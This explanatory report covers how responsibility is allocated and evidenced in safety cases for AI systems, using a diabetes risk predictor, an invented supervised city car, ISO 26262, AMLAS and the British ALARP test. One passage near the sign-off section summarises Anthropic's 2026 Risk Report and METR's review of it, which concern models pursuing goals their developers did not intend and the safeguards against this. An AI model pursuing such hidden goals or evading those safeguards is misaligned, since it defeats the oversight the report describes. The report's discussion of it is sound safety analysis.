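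Causing a harm does not by itself make someone liable or morally responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional crewless cargo ship. Its remote operator sees that it will hit another ship, but the connection fails before the operator can change course. The ship's AI system takes over. Salt has built up on the cameras, the system fails to identify the other ship in time, and several sailors die. Porter and colleagues consider causes first, then roles, then liability and finally moral responsibility. The operator's failure to steer is one of the causes, but the operator is not morally responsible for that failure because steering was impossible without a connection.

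They then ask whether the operator could have raised the alarm with the other ship, which adds a new action to the diagram. If the operator could have done this and did not, the operator might be morally responsible for the deaths after all. The shipowner is in a worse position, because the owner could probably have kept the cameras clean and foreseen what would happen if they were dirty.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, which is slightly too strict. Ryan and colleagues note in their preprint that someone can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the harm, as an employer can be for an employee's negligence. A team that drew liability lines only from the causes of an accident could leave out the party most able to pay.

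### The diabetes predictor

The York researchers tried the method on a tool they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. During a consultation, the tool rates a patient's risk as high or low, based on her recent test results. The rating covers the next six months and refers to a particular complication or a catastrophic event such as a heart attack. The tool serves as a second opinion and does not recommend treatment, but a wrong rating could still leave a patient untreated or lead to unnecessary treatment.

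The planned model of the tool's development includes the clinical staff who keep patient records, the companies and open-source projects that supply software, and the developer who trains and tests the predictor. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency approves the safety assessment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence publishes the clinical guidelines that helped the team decide what counts as high risk.

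The preprint gave no owner for one task, producing guidance on good practice in AI development, because guidance specific to medical AI was not yet established. The white paper assumes that the health regulator has this task, which may well be right. A team should still mark assumed owners in its diagram, because they otherwise look the same as owners who have agreed to do the work.

The planned model of the tool in use contains the clinician, the patient, the predictor and the patient's records. The clinician has a duty of care, and the patient has the task of answering questions about her health.

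The team then examined the training data. Among the records that showed how deprived a patient was, there were 20 from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the less deprived. The researchers do not know exactly why, but suggest that clinics had different testing and reporting procedures and that people in deprived areas found it harder to get health care.

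With so few records, and so many gaps in them, the predictor is more likely to be wrong about deprived patients. An overall test might not reveal this. Suppose it were wrong about 5% of less deprived patients and 20% of more deprived ones. In a test on 20,000 less deprived patients and 1,000 more deprived ones, it would make 1,200 mistakes, an error rate of just under 6%. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the tool was four times as likely to be wrong about a more deprived patient.

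It is hard to say who is responsible for the state of the data. One missed blood test makes almost no difference to the database, although thousands do. More importantly, clinical staff kept the records to treat patients, and developers only later reused them to train AI. Everyone may have done their job properly, yet nobody had the task of making the data suitable for a predictor. The white paper calls this a responsibility gap. Ryan and colleagues would still ask staff to explain how they kept their records if the answers might lead to better data.

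The team's solution was to add a task, compensation for bias, and give it to the AI developer, who has the necessary skills. The developer can use imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates, for example by inferring a patient's cholesterol from the results of similar patients. This cannot remove the whole problem. If most of the similar patients are less deprived, the estimates may be wrong in just the cases that matter. The analysed model therefore assumes that the developer has only partly succeeded:

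| Actor | Planned role | Possible failure | Responsibility after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical staff | Keep patient records | Biased training data | Causal, but tiny for each person |
| AI developer | Train and test the predictor; compensate for bias | Insufficient training and testing | Moral answerability |
| Predictor | Summarise its prediction* | Opposite of the correct prediction | Causal only |
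| Clinician | Decide on treatment, with a duty of care | Incorrect decision | Moral answerability, and perhaps civil liability |

The developer might have a good answer. Ryan and colleagues think a developer who reduced the bias as far as possible, and was open about what remained, has shown due diligence. They admit that nobody can prove a gap in the data caused a particular wrong prediction, because the predictor is opaque. But the developer could train one version with the compensation and one without, and compare their error rates for deprived patients. This would show whether the new task was worth doing, though not whether it would have saved a particular patient.

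### Warning the clinician

The remaining bias is a residual risk that the clinician has to know about. Ryan and colleagues say that the model gives her grounds to question predictions about deprived patients and to justify her decision if she disagrees. This is a benefit, but a general warning does not tell her whether a particular prediction is wrong. One of Lock and colleagues' standard questions about any responsibility is what information a person needs to discharge it. Here the clinician would at least need to see which of the patient's results were missing and how often the tool is wrong about similar patients. The warning also makes her position harder, because if she follows a wrong prediction about a deprived patient, she can no longer say that she had no reason to doubt it.

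A longer extract from the analysis, in the preprint, covers seven possible problems. For four of them, the remedies include giving priority to the clinician's expertise. Ryan and colleagues note that this could lengthen consultations and overload the clinician the tool is meant to help. The developer would need to apply the "overloaded" guideword to the revised plan and might conclude that someone else should be responsible for some of these remedies.

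In one of these four problems, the tool's prediction is correct but the clinician disagrees with it. Giving priority to her expertise would then preserve her mistake, and nobody in the consultation knows whether she or the tool is right. The analysis also recommends following patients' progress to see how the tool performs over time. This seems the better protection, because the records would eventually show whether the tool or the clinicians tended to be right when they disagreed.

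Another remedy is to use the tool's explanations, which list the patient features, such as body mass index, that most influenced a prediction. But according to the same analysis, the explanations may add little, because some features can have a similar influence whether the tool predicts a high or a low risk of a heart attack. The team would therefore be relying on a resource it had marked as insufficient. Tracing the "uses" lines in the diagram is a good way to catch this kind of mistake, if somebody does it after adding the remedies.

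### Evidence for the method

Responsibility modelling had an earlier success that did not involve AI. Lock and colleagues drew a diagram of the plan for evacuating Carlisle, a city in northern England, during a flood, and found that it assigned no agency to collect information about the evacuees. Related research on flood plans in the surrounding county of Cumbria found that several organisations were using evacuation lists that left out people staying in caravan parks. These mistakes were in real plans and could have led to deaths.

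The York method builds on this work and on *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011). The earlier models mostly describe who does what during an operation. Ryan and colleagues add the people who develop and regulate the technology, and labels for what each role becomes after a failure.

Lock and colleagues rate the likelihood and severity of each problem in words such as "low" or "severe", so that users can decide which to deal with first. The preprint's analysis of the diabetes predictor also omits these ratings, although a team that found 200 problems would badly need them. Lock and colleagues reported that their approach had been most useful for analysing responsibilities, and that using it to plan new ones needed further work. Planning new responsibilities is a large part of what Ryan and colleagues want to do.

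The diabetes example is weaker evidence than the flood plan because the researchers already knew from earlier work that the training data had serious problems. The model was valuable in helping them decide who should deal with the bias, but it did not reveal the bias.

The method also depends heavily on expert judgement. In their models of the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, Ryan and colleagues labelled the company's poor risk analysis as only causal in the preprint but made the company morally answerable in the white paper. They say they still need criteria for choosing between such labels. The guidewords vary too. The white paper's diabetes model uses "bias" and "opposite", which are not among the preprint's seven, so an assessor could not assume that two teams using the method had looked for the same failures.

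A stricter notation might help. *Formalising responsibility modelling for automatic analysis* argues that informal approaches lack the rigour needed for software design or automated analysis. A computer could check a formal model for tasks without an owner and repeat the check after every update, though this would not show whether an owner was competent or whether the team had forgotten to include a task.

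The method also has no agreed measure of an actor's causal contribution. A line marked "causal" looks the same whether the contribution was large or tiny. Philosophers have proposed several measures but disagree about which is right, and Ryan and colleagues leave the question for later work. They suggest that how much explanation we can reasonably ask of someone might depend on how much that person contributed.

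Answerability may not require exact shares of responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that making one more person responsible does not leave less responsibility for the others. On this view, the developer has to explain the training and the clinician has to explain the treatment, and neither is excused by the other's explanation. But if a court holds both the manufacturer and the hospital liable to a patient, somebody has to decide how much each will pay in compensation, and a diagram without weights will not help much.

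No one seems to have published a trial on a real system's safety case since the white paper. Ryan and colleagues suggest returning to the diabetes model after an incident to see whether it had identified the relevant problems. That would be informative, but it requires waiting for an incident. A quicker test would be to give two teams the same system, with one using an ordinary hazard analysis and the other adding a responsibility model, and compare how many unowned or impossible tasks each found.

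## Writing the allocation of responsibility into the safety case

A responsibility model may give a depot manager the task of checking that supervising drivers are alert, but a diagram is not evidence that he can do it. To put the task into the safety case, the team needs a claim specific enough to be proved false. For the invented city car, the claim could be "The depot manager checks every supervising driver by video at least once every 10 minutes, and stops the car if the driver is not paying attention."

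The claim needs an owner, and the team should record both the post and the person who holds it. A post alone leaves investigators guessing who was on duty, and a name alone goes out of date when that person changes jobs. The team also needs evidence that the owner has the competence, information, time and authority to do the task. Here is what that might look like, with invented figures, for a manager who watches 30 drivers:

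| What the manager needs | Evidence | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | He spotted 19 of 20 drowsy drivers in recorded footage | All the footage came from daytime shifts |
| Information | The video feed worked 99% of the time last month | He cannot see the eyes of a driver in sunglasses |
| Time | Each check takes 20 seconds | Thirty checks take the full 10 minutes |
| Authority | He may stop a car without asking anyone | His boss complains about lost fares whenever he does |

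The manager's lack of time is enough to defeat the claim, because a single phone call would put him behind. The company has to give him fewer drivers or hire a second manager before the team can treat the claim as supported.

*Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026), an opinion piece by a manager at the engineering firm Synoptix, applies a similar test to human oversight in general. The test is whether the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". If not, Cockburn argues, that person bears the liability without real control.

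The evidence should also reflect how people actually work. Habli and colleagues give the example of intravenous drugs in intensive care. Under the standard procedure, nurses wait for a written prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription could delay an urgent drug. A safety case that made nurses responsible for always getting a prescription first would give them a responsibility they cannot always meet.

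Tasks that software performs need a human owner too. The car's software gives the warning, but the head of the perception team, whose engineers build the obstacle detector, could own the claim that the warning comes in time. She would have to produce the tests and act on poor results.

### A takeover claim that fails

The city car's safety case relies on the claim that the supervising driver will take over in time. The evidence is a trial in which drivers braked within 1.5 seconds of a warning. Suppose an assessor discovers that those drivers knew a warning was coming.

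Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. An *undercutting* defeater gives grounds for doubting a claim, while a *rebutting* defeater gives grounds for believing the opposite. The assessor's discovery is an undercutting defeater, because ordinary drivers might still be just as quick but the trial is now only weak evidence that they are.

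The company runs a second trial in which 200 drivers each supervise the car for two uneventful hours, then get an unexpected warning 3 seconds before a collision. Only 120 of them (60%) respond within 3 seconds, which rebuts the claim. The car and these numbers are invented for illustration.

Even 60% is too high. The car's braking distance equals about one second of travel at full speed, so a driver has to brake within 2 seconds to stop short of the obstacle. A driver who responds after 2.5 seconds hits it at a reduced speed, and one who responds after 3 seconds hits it at 30 miles an hour. At least 400 drivers in 1,000 would respond too late to a warning that came on time, while only 1 warning in 1,000 comes late.

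The company could try to give drivers more time to respond. If nearly all of them responded within 8 seconds, the software would have to predict a collision 9 seconds ahead, when the car is still 120 metres away and the cyclist may not yet have turned into the road. Driving more slowly would help more. At 15 miles an hour, the car would take 6 seconds to travel the 40 metres it now covers in 3, and the driver would have about 5.5 seconds to start braking. But the company would need another trial to show that this was enough, and it may not want a car that holds up city traffic.

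If neither option works, the safety case can't rely on the driver for this task. The developer is again responsible for it and has to make the car brake by itself. The argument changes as follows.

**Before**

- **Claim:** the car stops before it hits an obstacle in its path.
  - The software warns the driver at least 3 seconds before a collision. *Owner:* head of perception. *Evidence:* track tests and simulated drives, with 1 late warning in 1,000.
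  - The driver takes over in time. *Owner:* supervising driver. *Evidence:* the second trial, which shows that this is false.

**After**

- **Claim:** the car stops before it hits an obstacle in its path.
  - The software detects the obstacle at least 3 seconds before a collision. *Owner:* head of perception. *Evidence:* the same tests.
  - The car starts braking within half a second of detecting the obstacle. *Owner:* head of braking. *Evidence:* none yet.
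  - The car does not brake hard when there is no obstacle. *Owner:* head of perception. *Evidence:* none yet.

In theory, the timing now works, since half a second of delay and one second of travel use only half of the 3 seconds. But the developer still has to show that the new brakes work. To be 95% confident that they fail less than once in 1,000 times, it would need about 3,000 realistic and independent tests without a failure. The change also creates a new hazard, because if the car brakes hard for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit it.

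The driver can still brake if she sees something, but the argument no longer depends on her doing so. She is still legally the driver, so the company should make clear to her that the new brakes do not excuse her from watching the road.

A cheaper response to the second trial would be to write "drivers must stay alert at all times" in the manual and leave the car as it was. Bloomfield and colleagues call a claim asserted without justification an assumption. The company would be making an assumption that its own trial had shown to be false, and the driver would take the blame.

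### Passing responsibility between companies

The head of braking may work for a different company from the head of perception. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, deals with this through a **development interface agreement** between customer and supplier. The companies each appoint a safety manager and agree who will do which safety activities and what information and documents they will exchange. For the city car, the agreement might require the brake supplier to test the response time and the manufacturer to report any fault it later finds on the road.

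Often the supplier does not know who its customer will be. A company that makes camera units for a dozen manufacturers can't tailor each one to a particular car. ISO 26262 lets it develop the unit as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about how customers will use the unit and shows that the unit is safe if those assumptions hold. The manufacturer that buys the unit has to check them against its own car. If one is false, somebody has to change the unit or the car.

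A **modular safety case** applies the same idea to the safety argument. Each company or team writes a module about its own part, stating what it claims and what it needs others to ensure. Habli and colleagues give the example of an aviation navigation system whose ground and aircraft equipment might each need their own safety argument within the overall case. Modules let a supplier keep some trade secrets and update its own argument without rewriting everyone else's. The danger is that a module may rely on others for something they don't ensure.

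Suppose the camera unit detects cyclists at 40 metres only if its lens is clean. Three companies might deal with this as follows:

| Company | Entry in its safety case | What it thinks the others will do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | "The lens is clean" (an assumption) | The manufacturer will ensure this |
| Car manufacturer | "The manual says to clean the lens daily" | The operator will follow the manual |
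| Fleet operator | "A contractor cleans the cars weekly" | The manufacturer has allowed for dirt |

Even if the manual contains the instruction and the contractor comes every week, the lens could still be dirty six days out of seven. The supplier has disclosed the assumption and the manufacturer has passed it on, but nobody has agreed to make sure it holds. The risk therefore has no owner, even though it appears in two of the three documents.

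The remedy is to match every assumption in one module with a claim in another, and to get the owner of that claim to accept it in writing. The operator would then have to find out what it was agreeing to. For example, if a fleet has 60 cars and cleaning the lens on each takes 5 minutes, cleaning them every day takes 5 hours of work a day. The operator might agree to pay for this and take responsibility for the risk of a dirty lens. If it refused, the manufacturer could take responsibility instead and fit a sensor that stops the car from setting off with a dirty lens.

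Cockburn calls confusion of this kind accidental complexity, because the organisations create it themselves through unclear handovers and undocumented connections. Cockburn's remedy is an explicit map of responsibilities across suppliers, integrators, deployers and operators that matches what each of them can actually change. Requiring two linked safety cases does not guarantee that anyone writes them. English health care requires them, but Cockburn cites research showing that only 25.6% of the digital technologies deployed in NHS organisations were fully assured.

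General-purpose AI models make the matching harder. Habli and colleagues point out that developers of these models rarely specify the context in which customers should use them. Much of the safety work on the models instead concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A hospital that built its diabetes tool on such a model might receive a long safety document with nothing about misreading kidney results. The hospital would then have no assumption to check and would have to make the whole argument about kidney results itself.

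### What the AI-specific methods add

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. The argument's overall claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the wider system. Developers build the argument in six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

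Habli and colleagues show how this works for an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 cases, clinicians had made a large change 3% of the time, but the first version of the model recommended one 35% of the time. The developers gave the model information about the change in dose and penalised it during training for recommending large changes. The revised model recommended a large change 8% of the time.

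This clearly links a danger that doctors understand to a change that engineers made, and an investigator could trace the link in either direction. Habli and colleagues name machine learning developers, systems engineers and experts such as clinicians as the main producers of the evidence, but they do not say who decides whether 8% is acceptable when clinicians managed 3%. A hospital using AMLAS would need to add that person's name, since the developers can measure the figure but have no authority to accept the risk for patients.

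Habli and colleagues wrote their paper to propose the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which places AMLAS inside a larger safety case. An argument about the AI model supports one about the whole system, which in turn supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. One of the ethical claims is that the developers have eliminated unacceptable combinations of roles, such as bearing the system's risk without benefiting from it. For the city car, this claim would require the team to consider the cyclist, who appears in an ordinary hazard analysis only as someone the car might hit.

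The argument about the whole system matters for ownership because a design change can move a safety task from one component to another. In a drone, for instance, a simple monitor could block sudden movements commanded by a learned flight controller. The controller can then meet a less demanding safety requirement, and more of the responsibility passes to whoever designed the monitor. Habli and colleagues warn that such monitors are harder to build for image recognition, because the monitor usually has no independent way to check what is in the picture.

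UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. The first edition required a safety argument and covered topics such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity and how the vehicle interacts with people who are not driving it (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020). The third edition added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023) and was still the latest in mid-2026.

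UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving or stands ready to intervene, so a manufacturer can't use it to support an argument that relies on a driver taking over. It does cover what people contribute outside normal operation, for example through maintenance, so it would still apply to the work of the person who cleans the lens.

Car manufacturers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, whether or not a human is driving, so it would suit the supervised city car better. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. The August 2024 draft had chapters on choosing a design and on data, and guidance on deriving safety requirements. A manufacturer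 that uses ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262 would still divide the work with its suppliers through a development interface agreement.

ISO/PAS 8800 is in its first edition, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The safety case should therefore state which edition the team followed. Otherwise, an investigator might judge the team's work against guidance that did not exist at the time.

### Independent assessment and sign-off

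People who have spent two years building a car are badly placed to notice flaws in the argument that it is safe. ISO 26262 therefore calls for assessors to be more independent as the danger increases. For the most critical functions, the assessor's management, resources and release authority must be independent of the department that built the product, so an assessor whose manager will miss a bonus if the launch is delayed does not qualify.

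The assessor should judge whether the evidence supports the claims in the safety case, and an executive with power over the budget and the release date should sign it and accept the residual risk. If the assessor also accepted the risk, nobody independent would be left to check that decision. When she signs, the executive should record what she saw, what the assessor objected to and any conditions she set, such as a speed limit until more test results arrive.

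An assessor also needs to check *why* a system is safe, because a safety case can be right that the system is safe but wrong about which safeguard makes it safe. This happened in 2026 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The report's numbered claims included that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

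METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

Who has to keep the risk low depends on why it is low now. If safeguards keep it low, the people who run them can keep the next model safe by maintaining them. If the risk is low because the models are not very capable, that protection could disappear with the next model, and safety would then depend mainly on the person who decides whether to release it. The makers of the city car could also mistake the reason for its safety record. After a year without a collision, they might credit their alert drivers when in fact hardly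 anyone cycled on the chosen streets.

Assessors can check a safety case only as far as its claims and the evidence the company shows them allow. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review, although it asked for no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders could not see it.

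A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The claim that a driver will brake within 2 seconds is much easier to assess, because a trial could disprove it.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as a living thing that should change with new evidence about how the system performs. For that to happen, somebody must have the task of reopening it. The company should decide who this is before the launch, because after an accident everyone will be busy and some people will have reasons to leave the document alone. For the city car, the division might be:

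| Event | Who reopens the safety case | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the AI model | Developer's safety manager | Every claim that relied on tests of the old model |
| New streets or operating hours | Operator's safety manager | Whether the tests covered the new conditions |
| Collision or near miss | Operator's safety manager, with the developer | Which claim turned out to be false |
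| Supplier changes a part | Manufacturer's safety manager | Whether the supplier's assumptions still hold |

Events like these are easy to spot, but a claim can also become false gradually. UL 4600 calls for manufacturers to define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether claims in the safety case still hold on the road. The operator of the city car could measure how long each lens goes without cleaning, and reopen the safety case if any lens goes longer than the supplier assumed.

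An update can also undermine a claim about how people behave, even when nobody expected it to affect them. Suppose the old software gave a false alarm about once an hour, and the new model gives one a week. The software has improved, but a driver who hardly ever hears a warning may pay less attention to the road. If the safety case still relied on the driver at all, the company would have to repeat its trial with the new software.

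Bloomfield and colleagues' template for updates includes one claim that the agreed change is adequate and another that the developers have implemented it adequately and deployed it correctly. The two claims may need different owners. For example, the safety manager might approve a good new model, but the operations team might accidentally install it on cars with an older camera.

The company needs to keep updating the safety case, but it also needs to keep an unchanged copy for each version of the system it deploys. Suppose the company releases version 7 of its software on 1 March, one of its cars hits a cyclist on 10 March, and the company releases version 8 on 20 March after testing it with cyclists at dusk. Anyone who reads only the latest safety case will find the dusk tests and may assume the engineers ran them before the crash. If the company also deleted its old results, nobody could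 tell what the engineers knew on 1 March.

The frozen copy should contain the argument and evidence as they stood at release, the accepted assumptions, the assessor's objections and the names of the owners at that time. It should also identify the exact software, trained model and data. If a model keeps learning after release, the developer has to save copies at set intervals so that the safety case can describe a definite version.

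The company also needs a record of which car was running which version, since an update may take weeks to reach a whole fleet. The people who wrote the safety case should not be able to alter the frozen copy. If they find a mistake, they can add a dated correction and leave the original text in place.

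## Showing that enough was done to reduce the risk

A frozen safety case can prove what a company knew and did before a crash, but the company may also have to show that it did enough. Under British workplace safety law, "enough" means reducing the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. In an American negligence case, it means taking reasonable care, which judges sometimes assess by simply comparing costs and benefits.

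### The reasonably practicable test

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A stretch of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued his employer. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, according to the legal charity CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

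Lord Justice Asquith described this as weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Coal Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, but it had not worked out which ones those were.

According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a safety measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

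The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), reduces the test to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it do it? Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a start-up running out of cash has to meet the same standard as a large manufacturer.

In a criminal trial, the company has to answer the second of these questions. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the accused must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). A company with a good safety case can produce a dated record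 of that thinking.

The Act's general duties do not give an injured cyclist a right to sue, so her own claim would usually be in negligence.

### A fleet of 200 cars

Suppose a company runs 200 supervised cars that together drive 12 million kilometres a year. It estimates that inattentive supervision causes one death per 100 million kilometres, or 0.12 deaths a year. It is considering two measures, each of which would halve that number. One is a camera that watches the supervisor's eyes and sounds an alarm when she looks away for too long. The other is a second supervisor in every car, which the company in the Tempe crash had stopped using.

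UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of draft HSE guidance, has a formula for such choices. The company may leave a measure out if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

where the disproportion factor is how many times the cost may exceed the benefit before the difference counts as gross. Assume a factor of 10 and a value of £2.5 million for each death prevented. All the figures for the fleet are invented.

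| | Driver monitor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | £60,000 | £8 million |
| Deaths prevented per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Benefit per year | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 0.4 | 53 |
| Cost ÷ benefit if the true death rate is ten times higher | 0.04 | 5.3 |

The company must fit the monitor, which would be worth buying even under an ordinary cost-benefit rule. It does not have to hire the second supervisors, because they cost 53 times the benefit. But if the true death rate is ten times the estimate, they cost only about 5 times the benefit, and the company must hire them.

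The answer for the second supervisor changes once the death rate passes about 5.3 per 100 million kilometres, which is well within the usual range of error. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites, HSE acknowledges that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The company cannot soon confirm the estimated rate from its own driving record. At that rate, the fleet would have one such death about every eight years. Even at ten times that rate, an average of 1.2 deaths a year, it would have a 30% chance of having none in its first year. To be 95% confident from road experience alone that the rate is no higher than the estimate, the company would need about 300 million kilometres without a death from this cause, which would take 25 years. By then it would have replaced the software many times, and drivers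 may pay a different amount of attention to each version.

This is why HSE thinks companies ought to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. It matters most when a company is using the calculation to justify leaving something out. The death rate is not the only assumption to test here:

- **The value of a death prevented.** HSE's guidance for hazardous sites uses an older figure of about £1 million. At that value the monitor costs exactly as much as it is worth, so the company must still fit it. The second supervisor costs 133 times the benefit, or 13 times at the higher death rate, and so stays above the limit of 10. The Department for Transport publishes values for preventing road collisions, and a real company should use the current ones.
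- **The order of the measures.** If the company fits the monitor first, a second supervisor can halve only the remaining risk. The ratio doubles to 107, or 10.7 at the higher death rate, which is just over the limit.
- **What counts.** The example leaves out injuries, which would add to the benefit. It also leaves out savings such as lower repair bills, which the company should subtract from the cost.

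### How much disproportion is gross

The limit of 10 is a rule of thumb. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. The usual numbers go back to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 if the risk was low and about 10 if it was high.

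The guidance for hazardous sites is stricter for risks on the edge of being unacceptable, where it sets a factor of *at least* 10. A company therefore can't assume that a measure costing 11 times its benefit is optional. These numbers come from nuclear and chemical plants, and a court might not apply them to cars.

Because the factor rises with the risk, underestimating the death rate makes the safety measure look like worse value and could also lead the company to use too low a factor. If the company thought its cars posed a low risk to the public and used a factor of 2, it would reject a second supervisor even at a ratio of 5.3, although the death rate that produces that ratio might justify a factor of 10.

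Some lawyers want to drop the word "gross". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court that describes the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended asking instead what is proportionate, given the level of risk. Nail's law firm had lobbied for almost exactly this test.

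The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) is more cautious. It promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The wider reforms were late by September, when some promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days overdue (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). A nuclear definition would not bind a car company, but the company's lawyers would probably cite it. Under a test of simple proportion, they would have a good argument against paying £8 million for a benefit of £1.5 million.

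### The Learned Hand formula

American negligence law has a well-known test that does without the word "gross". In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the fair comparison is between its cost and the *reduction* in expected loss.

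For the fleet, the monitor costs £60,000 and reduces the expected loss by £150,000, so the company would be negligent not to fit it. The second supervisor costs £8 million and, even at the higher death rate, reduces the expected loss by only £1.5 million. The formula therefore does not require a second supervisor, although the British test with a factor of 10 does. The two tests give different results for any measure that costs more than its benefit but not grossly more.

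The formula is less mechanical in practice than it looks. American judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, without giving them the formula, and jurors may react badly to a company that has put a price on a life. Hand himself wrote two years later that the difficulty came from applying a quantitative test to things that have no common measure.

### Why following a standard is not proof

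Most companies never do these calculations, because for ordinary hazards they can follow established good practice. HSE expects them to, and a company that wants to do something different must show that its measures are at least as effective. The nuclear regulator explains that "good" here does not mean "best". A measure also does not become compulsory just because a few ambitious companies have adopted it.

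But good practice is not law. The regulator's view of it is likely to persuade a court, according to ONR, but the court decides what was reasonably practicable. ONR ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry:

1. codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved
2. guidance that regulators publish
3. other written sources, such as national and international standards
4. unwritten but well-established industry practice

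The first kind has a special status. If an employer ignored a relevant approved code, a criminal court will find it in breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, the standards for AI in cars and for self-driving vehicles, are of the third kind. Following them gives a company useful evidence of care, but a prosecutor could still point to a cheap precaution missing from them.

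American law reached a similar position through another of Hand's cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device.

This kind of evidence is weaker for machine learning, where good practice is still unsettled. An engineer might report that the tests activated 90% of a network's artificial neurons, but nobody has established what percentage would make a driverless car safe.

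For a new technology, HSE advises companies to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider whether they can do more. It presumes that they will take any further measures they identify. So when experts agree less, a company has to justify more from first principles, with calculations like the one for the fleet, and it knows less about the numbers that go into them.

### A target and a claim of reasonable effort

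Some safety engineers propose dealing with this by making two separate claims about an AI component: that its failure rate is below a numerical target, and that its developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A component can satisfy either claim without the other. Software that misses 1 stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build, but it would be far too dangerous in a driverless car. Software that beats its target may still have a fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon. ONR makes the same distinction about nuclear plants. A risk can be unacceptable even though the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator whose risk is already very low may still have reasonably practicable improvements to make.

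A company could require its car to be at least as safe as a human driver. A much stricter target would be for the car to add almost nothing to people's existing risk of death. The company then has to work out what its target requires of each component. Suppose this means that, in the invented city car, no more than 1 warning in 1,000 may come late.

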